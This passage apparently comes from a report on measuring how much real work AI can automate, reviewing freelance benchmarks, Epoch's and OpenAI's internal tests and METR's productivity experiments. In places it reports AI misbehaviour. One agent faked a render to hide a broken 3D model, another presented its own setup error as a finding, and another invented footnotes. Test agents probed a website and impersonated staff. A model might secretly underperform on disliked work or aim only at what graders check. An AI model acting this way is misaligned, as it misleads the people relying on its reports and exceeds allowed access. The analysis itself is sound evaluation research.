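Better models explain only part of the rise. In the original tests, agents normally had an hour per project and could spend up to $30, though the average deliverable cost $2.34 to generate. For the July update, the Center for AI Safety gave them up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor when they needed one, and a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs. It raised the budget to $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. It also added a second agent that inspects the work as a demanding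 client would and sends it back for changes until it approves the work or the budget runs out.

The update has no score for an older model in the new setup, so it doesn't show how much of the rise from 4.2% to 15.8% came from the extra time, tools and checking. The three new models are easier to compare with each other because they all had the improved setup. Fable 5 completed about two and a half times as many projects as GPT-5.5, with a larger budget. A forecaster extrapolating the index also has to decide whether setups will keep improving at that rate.

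Even the better of Fable 5's failed attempts were not ready for a client. One project asked for a 3D model of an engagement ring with a stone of a different cut. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier AI models, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude.

On a bathroom design task, GPT-5.5 faked the picture of the finished room with an image generator. The picture looked good, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed and had no surface textures. A grader could discover this only by opening the 3D file.

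The Center tested whether an AI could do such checking. It built an automated judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate on four older agents matched the human graders' 3.3%. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human graders had passed 6.3% and 8.3%. It ranked the models in roughly the right order, but anyone relying on it would have recorded a jump to about 18%, more than twice the true figure. An automated grader that is accurate on older models can be badly wrong on newer ones, so a forecaster has to check it again whenever the models change.

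### Price, hours and success

Freelance records include prices, which could serve as weights if hours are missing. In the Remote Labor Index, price and hours are closely related, with a correlation of 0.785 on logarithmic scales. But weighting by price can make a result depend on very few projects. The index's most expensive project cost $22,500, so an AI that completed only that project would have an automation rate of 0.4% but would have earned nearly 16% of the total value.

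The first agents earned a smaller share of the available money than their automation rates might suggest. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned 1.2% of the money, or $1,720 of $143,991. It completed only six projects, so the difference could easily be due to luck.

In a larger set of results from July, however, the Center for AI Safety grouped projects by how long they had taken the freelancer and found that success rates were flat or rose slightly with length. The models still failed at some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing recorded music, but finished some pieces of digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. The Center therefore decided not to calculate time horizons for the index.

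It is harder to explain why price is not linked to success on SWE-Lancer, because the time a software task takes people usually does predict whether models succeed at it. A researcher who co-wrote METR's time-horizon paper considered price a decent stand-in for engineers' hours and did not know why the link was missing.

The Remote Labor Index result may come from the index's mix of fields. Longer jobs may well be harder for AI within a field such as video editing, but if the longest projects in the whole sample come from fields where AI is strong, the two effects can cancel out. This would not explain the SWE-Lancer result, because SWE-Lancer covers only one field.

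A flat relationship makes A(t) easier to forecast, because if AI succeeds as often on long jobs as on short ones, the share of projects it completes is a fair estimate of the share of hours. This may not hold for an organization's own work, since the two shares were far apart for the invented team.

### Upwork's own benchmark

Upwork's researchers could take these jobs directly from the company's own records instead of buying samples from freelancers. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests three models on 322 completed jobs.

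The selection began with fixed-price jobs that had a single milestone, meaning one delivery and one payment. It excluded hourly work because its scope and results are harder to define. A freelancer with experience in the field then checked whether each job post and its attachments contained everything needed to do the work. A job failed if it required substantial follow-up questions or access to something like the client's online shop. A second expert checked the jobs that remained.

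*Towards Real-World Evaluation of Agentic Work in Freelance Marketplaces*, by Terzolo, Yi and colleagues, describes an earlier version of the benchmark in which a program called a Qualification Agent assessed whether each job was feasible before people reviewed it. Upwork says the UpBench jobs were selected to give agents a fair chance, and that 90% of the budgets were between $10 and $200.

For each job, an expert wrote 5 to 20 criteria that a grader could check in a minute or two. A job counted as complete only if the AI's work met all the criteria marked critical or important. Freelancers graded the work, explained what was wrong, and let the AI try again.

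| Model | Completed on first attempt | Completed after one round of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% |

Yi and colleagues did not let the models retry without feedback, so some of the improvement may come simply from having a second attempt.

The scores may be too low for other reasons. The agents had no web access, yet one of the sample jobs Upwork published requires copying a list of banks from a website. Some criteria are also odd. One client asked for a 500-word medical blog post and promised to supply the topic later, but the criteria require an exact title about the causes of obesity and several mentions of a particular doctor. Unless the attachments contained these details, an AI could only have met the criteria by luck. Similarly, some models failed SWE-bench tests because they chose a different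 function name.

However, the criteria leave out taste, polish and communication, which affect whether a real client is happy. The scores therefore overestimate how often clients would accept the work.

The two Upwork-based benchmarks came out within weeks of each other in late 2025, with very different results. GPT-5 completed 19.6% of the jobs in UpBench and 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 19.9% and 0.8%. The benchmarks differed in their grading, the agents' tools and the jobs themselves. Yi and colleagues chose simple jobs for UpBench and had no design category, while Mazeika and colleagues chose mostly design, video, 3D and audio projects for the Remote Labor Index and left out writing. Knowing only that a benchmark contains real paid freelance jobs is therefore not enough to predict how many of them an agent will complete.

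*Upwork's New Human+Agent Productivity Index Reveals Up to 70% Boost* (Rabinovich, 2025) puts jobs like those in UpBench at less than 6% of the value of work on Upwork. If Claude Sonnet 4 could do 40% of those jobs by value and no other work on Upwork, it would cover less than 2.4% of the total value.

### What outsourcing leaves out

All these benchmarks sample work that somebody chose to outsource. A company can outsource a task when it can write down what it wants, hand over the files and judge the result. Freelance jobs therefore depend little on context even before a benchmark builder filters them, and UpBench's check for follow-up questions lowers this dependence further. Forecasts of when employees' work will be automated will tend to be too early if they rely on such jobs, because employees also do work that is too hard to explain to a stranger.

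The medical blog post task in UpBench was originally a trial. The client was hiring a writer for more than 45 hours a week and wanted to see whether they would get along. The full-time job would have involved learning what each doctor wanted and what their patients searched for, which no 500-word assignment can test.

Outsourced jobs also leave most of the integration work with the client. Suppose a furniture company pays a freelancer for 12 hours of work on product drawings, and its own staff spend another eight hours choosing and measuring the chairs, correcting the drawings and fitting them into the catalog. If AI replaces the freelancer, it automates 60% of the project's hours but none of the employees' hours. A benchmark built from the freelancer's records would count this as complete automation, so it too would lead to forecasts that overstate how much of employees' work AI can do.

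The recorded hours have a similar bias. A freelancer often has to learn how the client's products and files work, which an employee already knows. The same unfamiliarity slowed METR's contractors. If a forecaster weights employees' work by freelancers' hours, the tasks that are easy to hand over will get too much weight.

The mix of fields biases the Remote Labor Index in the opposite direction. Much of its work requires an AI to look at pictures, listen to sound and operate design programs, while most office workers spend more of their time on text, spreadsheets and messages. The first GDPval results showed that AI was much better at office documents, at least when the index came out. The index would therefore give automation dates that are too late for accountants or administrators. This bias mostly disappears for in-house video editors or 3D artists, but the biases from context and integration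 remain.

Mazeika and colleagues describe the index as highly representative of remote knowledge work. Their evidence is strongest for project length, which matches that of a random sample of Upwork jobs. For type of work, they compared the index only with the names of Upwork's categories, and they note that actual jobs are more skewed toward software. So the index has too little software work even as a sample of Upwork, which probably lowers scores on it.

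The choice of past projects could also lower the scores. Freelancers decided which work to sell to the researchers and may have picked projects they were proud of. The AI would then be compared with better work than the average client gets.

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services is shifting as AI use grows. If clients stop hiring people for jobs that AI does well, a new sample of freelance jobs will contain fewer of them, and AI's score could stay flat while its abilities improve. UpBench could have this problem because Upwork plans to refresh it with new jobs. The Remote Labor Index avoids it by keeping the same projects, most of them from the past five years or so, but it will represent the current market less well over time.

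A forecaster can still use freelance results to estimate a range for how much of employees' work AI can cover. Let s be the share of employees' hours spent on tasks that the company could hand to a freelancer, and let r be the share of those hours that AI can cover, after adjusting for the mix of fields. AI then covers at least s·r of all hours, and at most r if it does no better on the rest of the work. With s at 25% and r at 40%, A(t) would be between 10% and 40%. The upper limit could be too low, since some work that companies keep in-house, such as answering routine emails, may be easy for an AI with access to the right files. To narrow the range, forecasters would need to test AI on the work that companies don't send out.

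## Organizations that test AI on their own work

An organization can test AI on work it would never send to a freelancer, and the people who would use the output can judge whether it is good enough. Epoch AI and OpenAI have both published results from their own tests of this kind.

### Three tasks from a researcher's job

In February 2026 Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, had AI agents attempt three tasks that Epoch's staff had already done. He picked tasks that matter in his work and that he expected to be fairly hard for AI. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each to reflect how he normally uses AI. He counted an attempt as a success only if he would use the result.

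| Task | What the AI produced | Ho's chance of success by the end of 2026 | When Ho put the chance at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | A working site with wrong numbers and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Analyze data and write an article for publication | A readable article that Ho would rather have rewritten from scratch | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
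| Move a finished article from Google Docs to Substack and Epoch's website | The main text on Substack, with made-up footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

The website belongs to GATE, Epoch's model of how AI automation could affect the economy. The model has more than 40 parameters. Ho gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the academic paper, the original site, descriptions of the graphs and the range of each parameter. Many of the copy's predictions were far from the official ones, including much lower growth in world output, and users could not compare two sets of parameters. But the copy looked convincing, and someone who had never used the original would have had little reason to doubt its graphs.

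For the article, Ho asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write a piece he had already written himself, on how well a group of forecasters had predicted AI progress in 2025. Claude had the survey questions and results, along with Epoch's earlier articles as a guide to style. Its first draft had no graphs or links, skipped some of the questions, and explained the forecasters' mistakes with unsupported claims. Ho's colleagues usually comment on his drafts, so he gave Claude about 40 comments over two rounds. Claude added the graphs and links but introduced new problems, such as text in the wrong part of a graph.

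Publishing an article takes staff about two hours, mostly for tedious work such as adding footnotes to Substack by hand and pasting in tables as screenshots. Claude, working through a browser extension, could not copy the whole document and began reading it one screenshot at a time. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent, copied the main text but invented some footnotes and left others out. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than 10,000 subscribers. Most benchmarks cannot capture a mistake like that. The Remote Labor Index, for example, left out jobs on clients' live systems.

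### How Ho's dates have held up

Ho found the article easier to do himself than the website, yet he expected AI to take longer to master the article, partly because AI companies have more to gain from coding. The United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with a median pay of $133,000, compared with around 350,000 writing jobs at roughly $70,000. Multiplying jobs by pay gives about $226 billion for software and $25 billion for writing, a ratio of about nine to one. Writing is also harder to grade, which makes it harder to train a model to do it well. Ho saw no trend he could extrapolate for the article and called his estimate "vibes-based forecasting".

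Ho could use METR's time horizons to forecast whether AI could build the website. He expected AI to have a 50% chance of completing one-day tasks by the end of 2026, and he guessed that the site would take several days for a person who knew the paper. If that means three eight-hour days, METR's curve with its average slope gives a 28% chance of success. Ho settled on 10%, partly because the simulation is numerically unstable and its bugs might appear only after many people had tried the site.

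Time horizons have grown faster than Ho expected, and the main number behind his forecast for the website was out of date within months. By November GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take people about a working week, and a 40-hour horizon raises the chance in the same calculation to 61%. Both percentages are probably too high, because METR counts the hours a newcomer would need, and someone who knew the paper would need fewer. They also depend on Ho being no harder to satisfy than an automated grader.

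AI has also become better at operating a computer, which was the main obstacle to publishing the article. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a test in Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, in which models play the video game Slay the Spire by clicking on the screen. In six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of their runs at the basic difficulty. Models know a lot about the game, which is nearly a decade old, but they also did reasonably well on this year's sequel. This progress makes Ho's date of mid-2028 for publishing look cautious, although mistakes matter less in a game than on a mailing list.

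Ho did not treat the latest of these dates as the date when AI would take his job. He expected his days to look much the same for another year or two. Between 2027 and 2029, he expected AI to take over large parts of his current work, while he spent more time managing AI systems and doing work that is hard to explain to them. He did not expect AI to be able to do the whole job until a handful of years after that. He thinks people who define a job as a few tasks and forecast when AI will do them usually pick dates that are too early, because they don't see the other bottlenecks until they reach them.

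The trial is limited because Ho alone chose the tasks, wrote the instructions and judged the results. Some of the failures may be due to the tools or to how he used them, and he acknowledges that heavier users can get much more out of the same models. But the trial took only a few hours, so almost anyone could do something similar, and he would like people in other fields to try.

### Epoch's 11 tasks

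Epoch expanded the idea into the Epoch Automation Reports, first published in October 2026. The tasks come from the regular work of Epoch's staff. Mantell and Stewart list five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design, which includes planning experiments. Epoch gave 11 tasks to six models.

Each model got about as much context as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help, so unlike a new employee, it could not ask a colleague what a request meant. The models had far more context than GDPval's self-contained prompts provide, and they had to find the relevant parts themselves. They had less context than an experienced employee has, and METR's comparison of maintainers with contractors showed that familiarity can make a person much faster.

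Giving an agent its own account also limits the damage it can do. In three incidents in October 2026, agents in another organization's safety evaluation probed Epoch's website for weaknesses and impersonated staff, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The agents got no private data, and the evaluation was not part of the Automation Reports. But anyone who tests agents on real work has to decide how many real systems to let them use. An agent with too little access may fail for lack of information, while too much access could turn a failed test into a security breach or a message to customers.

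Epoch scored the work against a rubric listing what it would expect from an employee doing the same task. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra roughly tied for the lead, with an average of 65%.

The leading models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst where they had to use judgment or infer a pattern from examples. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even with the well-defined tasks. Some organizations, such as hospitals and law firms, may not be willing to send confidential files to an outside company. If they can use only models that run on their own computers, AI will be able to take over their work later than the leading models' results suggest.

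### Why 65% is a failed task

An employee who met 65% of the requirements would have to do more work before anyone could use the result. Hong and colleagues report that Epoch would have rejected the work on every task, or sent it back for revision, if a person had submitted it, so aᵢ was 0 for every task in the formula for A(t).

The score is also a poor guide to how much time AI would save. Suppose a research report takes a person ten hours, and an AI's draft scores 65% by meeting 13 of the 20 items on the rubric. An editor who doesn't know which seven items are wrong needs two hours to check all 20. If those seven are missing links and badly labeled graphs, the editor might fix them in an hour, and the AI has saved seven hours. If one of them is a badly designed experiment, somebody may need nine hours to run it again and rewrite the conclusions. The report then takes 11 hours, one more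 than without AI.

Hong and colleagues suggest that much of the models' score may have come from the easier items. For example, the models could propose promising research directions but struggled to turn them into feasible experiments.

In a pilot experiment, a small trial run before a full study, GPT-6 Astra had to test other AI models and limit the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) each could use. It set the limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An experienced researcher would have noticed the blank answers, raised the limit and run the test again.

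This kind of error is harmful because it is easy to miss. Someone who reads only the conclusion sees a clear result, and has to check the raw output to discover that the result came from the experiment's own settings. If nobody does, Epoch might plan a larger study around a false finding.

On a graphic design task, Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but put so much information in its graph that readers would have struggled to understand it. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart. Fable had to infer from the examples what information Epoch's designers had left out.

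### The task that Epoch dropped

Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on its first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates basic chart-making in its daily work. This is the most direct evidence of automation among the results, since the staff who judged the charts acceptable now use them.

An organization could easily list making a basic chart and designing a graphic under the same category of task, even though AI can usually make the chart but not design the graphic. Epoch AI split up the tasks on its list of AI research work because of differences like this.

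But dropping the task makes the test less useful to a forecaster. Counting the chart task along with 11 tasks that AI failed gives a pass rate of one in 12, or 8%, while leaving it out gives zero. If Epoch removes each task once AI can do it, the pass rate on the remaining tasks will stay close to zero however much work Epoch hands over to AI. A forecaster should keep solved tasks in the count and record the date on which AI first met the standard for each.

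A count of zero from 11 tasks is weak evidence. If the tasks were a random sample of Epoch's work, AI might still be able to do as much as 24% of that work's tasks, at the 95% confidence limit. They are not a random sample, so the true share could be higher still.

### A record index score and another failure

Epoch repeated the exercise within a month, testing Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 174, a record and more than the earlier trend would have predicted. The leaders had scored 169 in October, but Epoch changed its calculation method between the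 two dates.

This does not show that benchmarks are rising without any effect on real work, because a model that met 95% of the rubric would fail the pass/fail standard, as would one that met 66%. Forecasters therefore have to follow the rubric scores as well as the number of passes, even though an average score does not translate directly into an automation date. Two rounds less than a month apart are also too close together to show a trend.

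The comparison with the index is more useful for choosing a model. In October, Fable 5.1 tied with GPT-6 Astra on Epoch's work, although its index score of 166 was three points lower. A small difference on a general index is therefore a poor reason for an organization to choose one model over another for its own tasks.

### OpenAI's pull requests and bottlenecks

AI companies have a further reason to test models on their own work. A model that could do their researchers' jobs might greatly speed up the development of its successors, and OpenAI treats this as a possible danger. The system cards that accompany its models report the results of its safety tests, which have included two built from its own records.

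One evaluation uses pull requests by OpenAI's employees. An AI agent gets a copy of the company's code as it was before an employee changed it, along with a written description of the change. The agent edits the code, and hidden tests determine whether it has succeeded. The evaluation resembles SWE-bench, but the code is private and people write the descriptions and tests specifically for it.

The other, called OpenAI-Proof Q&A, has 20 problems that each delayed a major project by at least a day. They include unexplained slowdowns, strange measurements during training and subtle bugs. The model gets the code and the files from the run that went wrong, and has to find the cause. Its answer either passes or fails.

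These problems are harder to guess from public material than most benchmark tasks, and OpenAI knows how long they delayed its own staff. Both tests still leave out parts of the work. The people who write pull request descriptions remove much of the ambiguity. METR also found that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests on SWE-bench Verified. In the bottleneck test, somebody has already noticed the problem and gathered the relevant files. The staff who first faced the problem may have had to do both themselves, and also decide whether it was worth stopping the project.

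The problems OpenAI chose, which held up a major project for a day or more, are rare and difficult, so a model could score low on them and still do much of the company's routine engineering. A high score would be alarming for safety, but a forecaster still could not tell from it what share of hours AI could take over. The pull requests are closer to ordinary work, although they cover only changes that a program can test.

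Because the tasks are private, outsiders can't check whether they are fair or whether OpenAI's models have seen the same code in training. Publishing the tasks would let other developers train on them and would reveal the company's research methods.

OpenAI found that its models did worse on its employees' real tasks than on METR's original suite. This finding is credible partly because OpenAI sells these models and has little reason to understate their performance, but the size of the gap applies only to OpenAI's work.

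### The same work under another name

A model's score on an organization's own tasks could also depend on what it believes the work is for. For example, a model with ethical doubts about debt collection might accept a debt collector's coding tasks but secretly put less effort into them. It might complete 20 of 100 tasks when the instructions name the debt collector, and 30 of the same 100 when they name a charity.

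A forecaster who saw only the debt collector's result would underestimate by a third what this model could do on these tasks. The forecaster would also misjudge how to raise the score, because a more capable model might be no more willing to do the work.

A company whose work raises ethical questions, such as a debt collector or a weapons manufacturer, has the most reason to look for this effect. It could give the model the same task twice, with different accounts of who wants the result and why. If the scores differ, the test measures the model's willingness as well as its ability.

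Models may also respond to being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. An agent that works out what the grader will check could concentrate on that and neglect the rest. This is easier with an explicit list of requirements than with an ordinary request from a manager. Epoch gives the model a workspace and a job to do, which makes the test look more like normal work, although a model could still suspect it is being tested.

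### Comparing the results of different organizations

Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, reviewed GPT-6 Astra much more favorably. Its staff had early access and tried the model on every practical task they could think of, using more than 20 billion tokens. They concluded that Astra belonged to a new class of models that are fully capable AI engineers.

Epoch and Latent Space could both be right. Epoch also found the leading models strongest at engineering, but its tasks included graphic design and planning research. Epoch allowed one attempt with no help, whereas people who work with a model for days can correct it, rephrase the request and learn which jobs to give it. Latent Space was also working with a model that its developer had chosen to share early, and people usually first judge a new model against the previous one, which is a much easier standard than an employee's work.

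Averaging the two verdicts would make no sense, because the organizations gave the model different tasks and had different standards. Averaging the percentages would make no sense either, because Epoch's 65% is a share of rubric items, while OpenAI's bottleneck test counts problems solved. Even if two organizations used the same kind of rubric, one might list 50 small requirements and the other five large ones, and the same work would get different scores.

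Staff who do the work notice errors that an outsider would miss. Ho knew roughly what GATE's graphs should look like, so he could tell that the copy was wrong. But insiders have opinions about AI and may have an interest in the result. A designer who worries about being replaced may judge a cluttered chart harshly, and a manager who has just paid for an AI service may be generous. In METR's study, the maintainers didn't know whether they were reviewing a person's code or an AI's, and they accepted only 68% of the human solutions that projects had previously merged. An organization could also hide the source of the work from its reviewers by mixing employees' first drafts in with the AI's output. Without such a comparison, it is testing AI against what it expects of its staff, which may be better than their usual first drafts.

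Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recommends testing AI with the methods people already use to judge one another's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' solutions. Most organizations have similar checks, such as code review, editing or a manager's approval, so they can test AI without inventing a new scoring system. But an editor's approval reflects the taste of one publication, whereas the Olympiad gives everyone the same problems and has refined its grading over decades.

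The same article welcomes CRUX, a group of researchers who run evaluations that can't be graded automatically and have also collected one-off experiments like Ho's. Such a collection can show whether AI fails in the same ways in different workplaces, for example by presenting a faulty setup as a discovery. It can't show how common those failures are, because the experimenters choose which tasks to try and whether to write about them.

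All these tests also lean toward important or difficult work. Ho chose tasks he thought would be hard for AI, OpenAI chose problems that had delayed major projects, and Epoch removed a task that had become easy. None of them tested the short, routine jobs that fill much of an office day, such as answering a supplier's question or updating a calendar. AI may already do many of those well enough to use, so an organization that measured only its hardest work could underestimate A(t). It could also overestimate A(t) if the routine jobs depend on things only the staff know.

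## Randomized experiments on developers' own issues

An organization that picks test tasks by hand can't easily tell how typical they are. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, developers did most of the picking themselves. They listed issues they wanted to get done, and METR randomly selected the ones on which they could use AI.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. METR paid them $150 an hour. The developers forecast how long each issue would take with AI and without it, and then a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on that issue. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude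 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They submitted the finished work for normal review, made the changes reviewers requested, and reported how long they had spent.

Because the developers defined each issue before random assignment, AI couldn't affect what counted as a task. Earlier studies often counted lines of code or pull requests, which can rise without anyone getting more done, for example when people split the same work into smaller pieces.

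The list also included work that a sample from the projects' trackers would have missed, since about half of the issues had no formal entry there. But METR had asked the developers to split any job longer than two hours, and the list left out code review and design discussions. One developer described the issues as normal work "sampled from the small end".

### Slower with the tools of early 2025

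The developers completed 136 issues with AI allowed and 110 without it. With AI they took 19% longer, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the issues that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts. The researchers corrected for this with a regression:

log Tᵢ = α + β·AIᵢ + δ·log Fᵢ + εᵢ

Here Tᵢ is the time issue i took, AIᵢ is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, Fᵢ is the forecast of the time without AI, and εᵢ is the variation that the other terms don't explain. The percentage change in time due to AI is e^β − 1, so a β of about 0.17 corresponds to the 19% increase.

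The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the experiment they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine learning experts predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. Although the developers misjudged AI's effect on their times, they were fairly good at judging which issues would take longest, as their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

This result gives organizations a reason to doubt their staff's estimates of how much time AI saves. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Better tools may explain much of that reported speedup, but METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier result, estimated smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group. Seven respondents put their gain at ten times or more on at least two questions.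 METR could inspect the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

Becker and colleagues looked for evidence on 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found that five probably contributed:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have kept using it when it was slowing them down.
- They knew their projects very well. The slowdown was larger on issues where they had more experience with that type of task.
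- The projects were large and complex, with more than a million lines of code on average. Developers described AI making unwanted changes in other parts of a program.
- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and those who rejected them had often spent time checking or repairing them first.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge, such as why an odd line of code had to stay for the sake of older software.

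Finally, the effect of AI help can depend on context. An AI that helps a newcomer catch up may slow down someone who already knows the answer.

The researchers found evidence against six other explanations. Developers used AI in only three of the 54 recordings of issues where it was forbidden. Using the length of screen recordings instead of the developers' reported times made almost no difference. Most developers used leading models of the time. Evidence on the other ten explanations was unclear, and the researchers warn that they had too little data to be confident about any single factor.

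The result applies to experienced developers working on mature projects, mostly with models available in February and March 2025. Becker and colleagues thought AI might already speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better models could do so in the setting they studied. The 19% figure is not a sound estimate for the tools of late 2026.

### The issues that developers kept back

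METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories, and METR again randomized each task. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
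| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates are speed-ups, but both intervals include zero. METR believes developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers these data very weak evidence of how much more.

The main problem was that developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without it. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had left some tasks off their lists for the same reason. One avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Others submitted issues but did not finish some of those randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of them. METR had also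 cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

A hypothetical example shows how this affects the estimate. A developer has ten issues that would each take two hours without AI. AI saves only a little time on six of them and completes most of the work on the other four.

| | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six issues where AI helps a little | 12 | 10.8 | 10% |
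| Four issues where AI helps a lot | 8 | 2 | 75% |
| All ten issues | 20 | 12.8 | 36% |

If she withholds the four issues because she can't face doing them by hand, the experiment will estimate a saving of 10% instead of 36%. The coin flip is still fair, and 10% is the right answer for the six issues she submitted. Recruiting a thousand more developers who behave as she does would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct for the missing issues.

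An experimenter who knew how much work was missing could put limits on the error. Let s be the measured saving, w the share of hours that developers withheld, and u the unknown saving on those hours. The saving on all the work is (1 − w)·s + w·u. In the example, w is 40% and s is 10%. If AI helps at least as much on the withheld issues as on the others, u is between 10% and 100%, and the true saving is between 10% and 46%. Developers could make this calculation possible by listing the issues they refuse to do by hand, with a forecast of the hours, even if those issues stay out of the experiment.

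METR did not have this information. The 30% to 50% figure is the share of developers who withheld some work, not the share of work withheld. METR thinks the missing tasks and people are a minority but include the most active AI users.

The blog post *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) tried to use METR's published data to estimate the size of the bias. The speed-up was 6% over the whole sample, 12% on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who gained most had a speed-up of about 25%. TFD estimated a speed-up of about 20% by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled the ones with the largest gains in the data.

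TFD offers this only as a rough guide, and it could be wrong in either direction. The assumption that half are missing is probably too high. But developers kept back the kind of issue that takes two hours instead of 20, a time saving of 90%, which is far larger than any in TFD's estimates.

Time was also hard to measure in the experiment. Developers who gave an issue to an AI agent often worked on something else while they waited, so they found it hard to report how long the first issue had taken. If they counted the waiting, AI would look slower than it was.

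### Comparing one model with the next

METR considered several other designs. One was to run shorter, better-paid experiments so that developers would accept the rules. Another was to assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none, which would remove the reason to withhold particular tasks, but even fewer people would agree to take part.

In November METR piloted a design in which every participant can use AI and works on the same assigned task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that each participant had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model (training it further on new data). Participants were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

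This avoids the withholding problem but gives up the list of real issues, and a result from one task can't represent a backlog. The figure is also relative to another AI. *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, recommends such comparisons between successive models because people are less and less willing to work without AI. To find out how much time AI saves over unaided work, researchers would have to link these comparisons to older records of people working alone. METR's time-horizon tasks have such records, but according to the proposal, the tasks are getting out of date and AI can now do them without a person.

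Another METR researcher estimated time savings without running an experiment. METR (2026) took 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members using Claude Code, had a language model estimate how long each task would have taken without AI, and compared that with the time people had spent. The estimated savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. The researcher treats these figures as a soft upper limit and believes the true productivity gain is much lower. The transcripts cover only work that people chose to do with Claude Code, whereas the experiment lost the tasks that people most wanted to do with AI, so the two are biased in opposite directions.

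### Queues that workers don't choose

Withholding is less of a problem where a company assigns the work. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, tested an AI assistant on its own customer service queue for four weeks in early 2024. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI in Action* that the company randomly gave the assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 fairly new service workers. An algorithm sent customers to both groups in the same way, so nobody could hold back the chats where AI would help. The assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it, and workers could send, edit or ignore its suggestions.

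Workers with access to the assistant identified the problem 7.9% faster, but their chats were only 1.1% shorter, or about five seconds in an average chat of nearly eight minutes. They used a suggestion in about a fifth of chats. Adjusting for this, Ni and colleagues estimate that using the assistant shortened chats by 4.1%. Customers gave slightly better ratings, but were as likely as before to come back with the same problem within three days. Quality fell among the workers who had the best ratings before the trial, possibly because the tool disrupted how they handled several chats at once.

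The time saved is also hard to interpret. Workers handled between two and three chats at once on average, so a shorter chat doesn't mean the company paid for fewer minutes of work.

Customers in the queue first talked to a chatbot, and only those whose problems it had not solved could go on to a person. The experiment didn't cover the chats that the chatbot handled alone, which were the automated part of the work. If the chatbot improved, the workers would be left with harder chats, and the assistant might save them less time even as AI took over more of the whole queue.

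Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied a much wider set of queues, using records of coding, Jira tickets and calendars from 718 firms between 2021 and early 2026. They compared firms that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all, assuming the firms would otherwise have followed similar paths. This is weaker than random assignment because early adopters may differ in other ways, but developers have no experimental assignment to avoid by withholding tickets.

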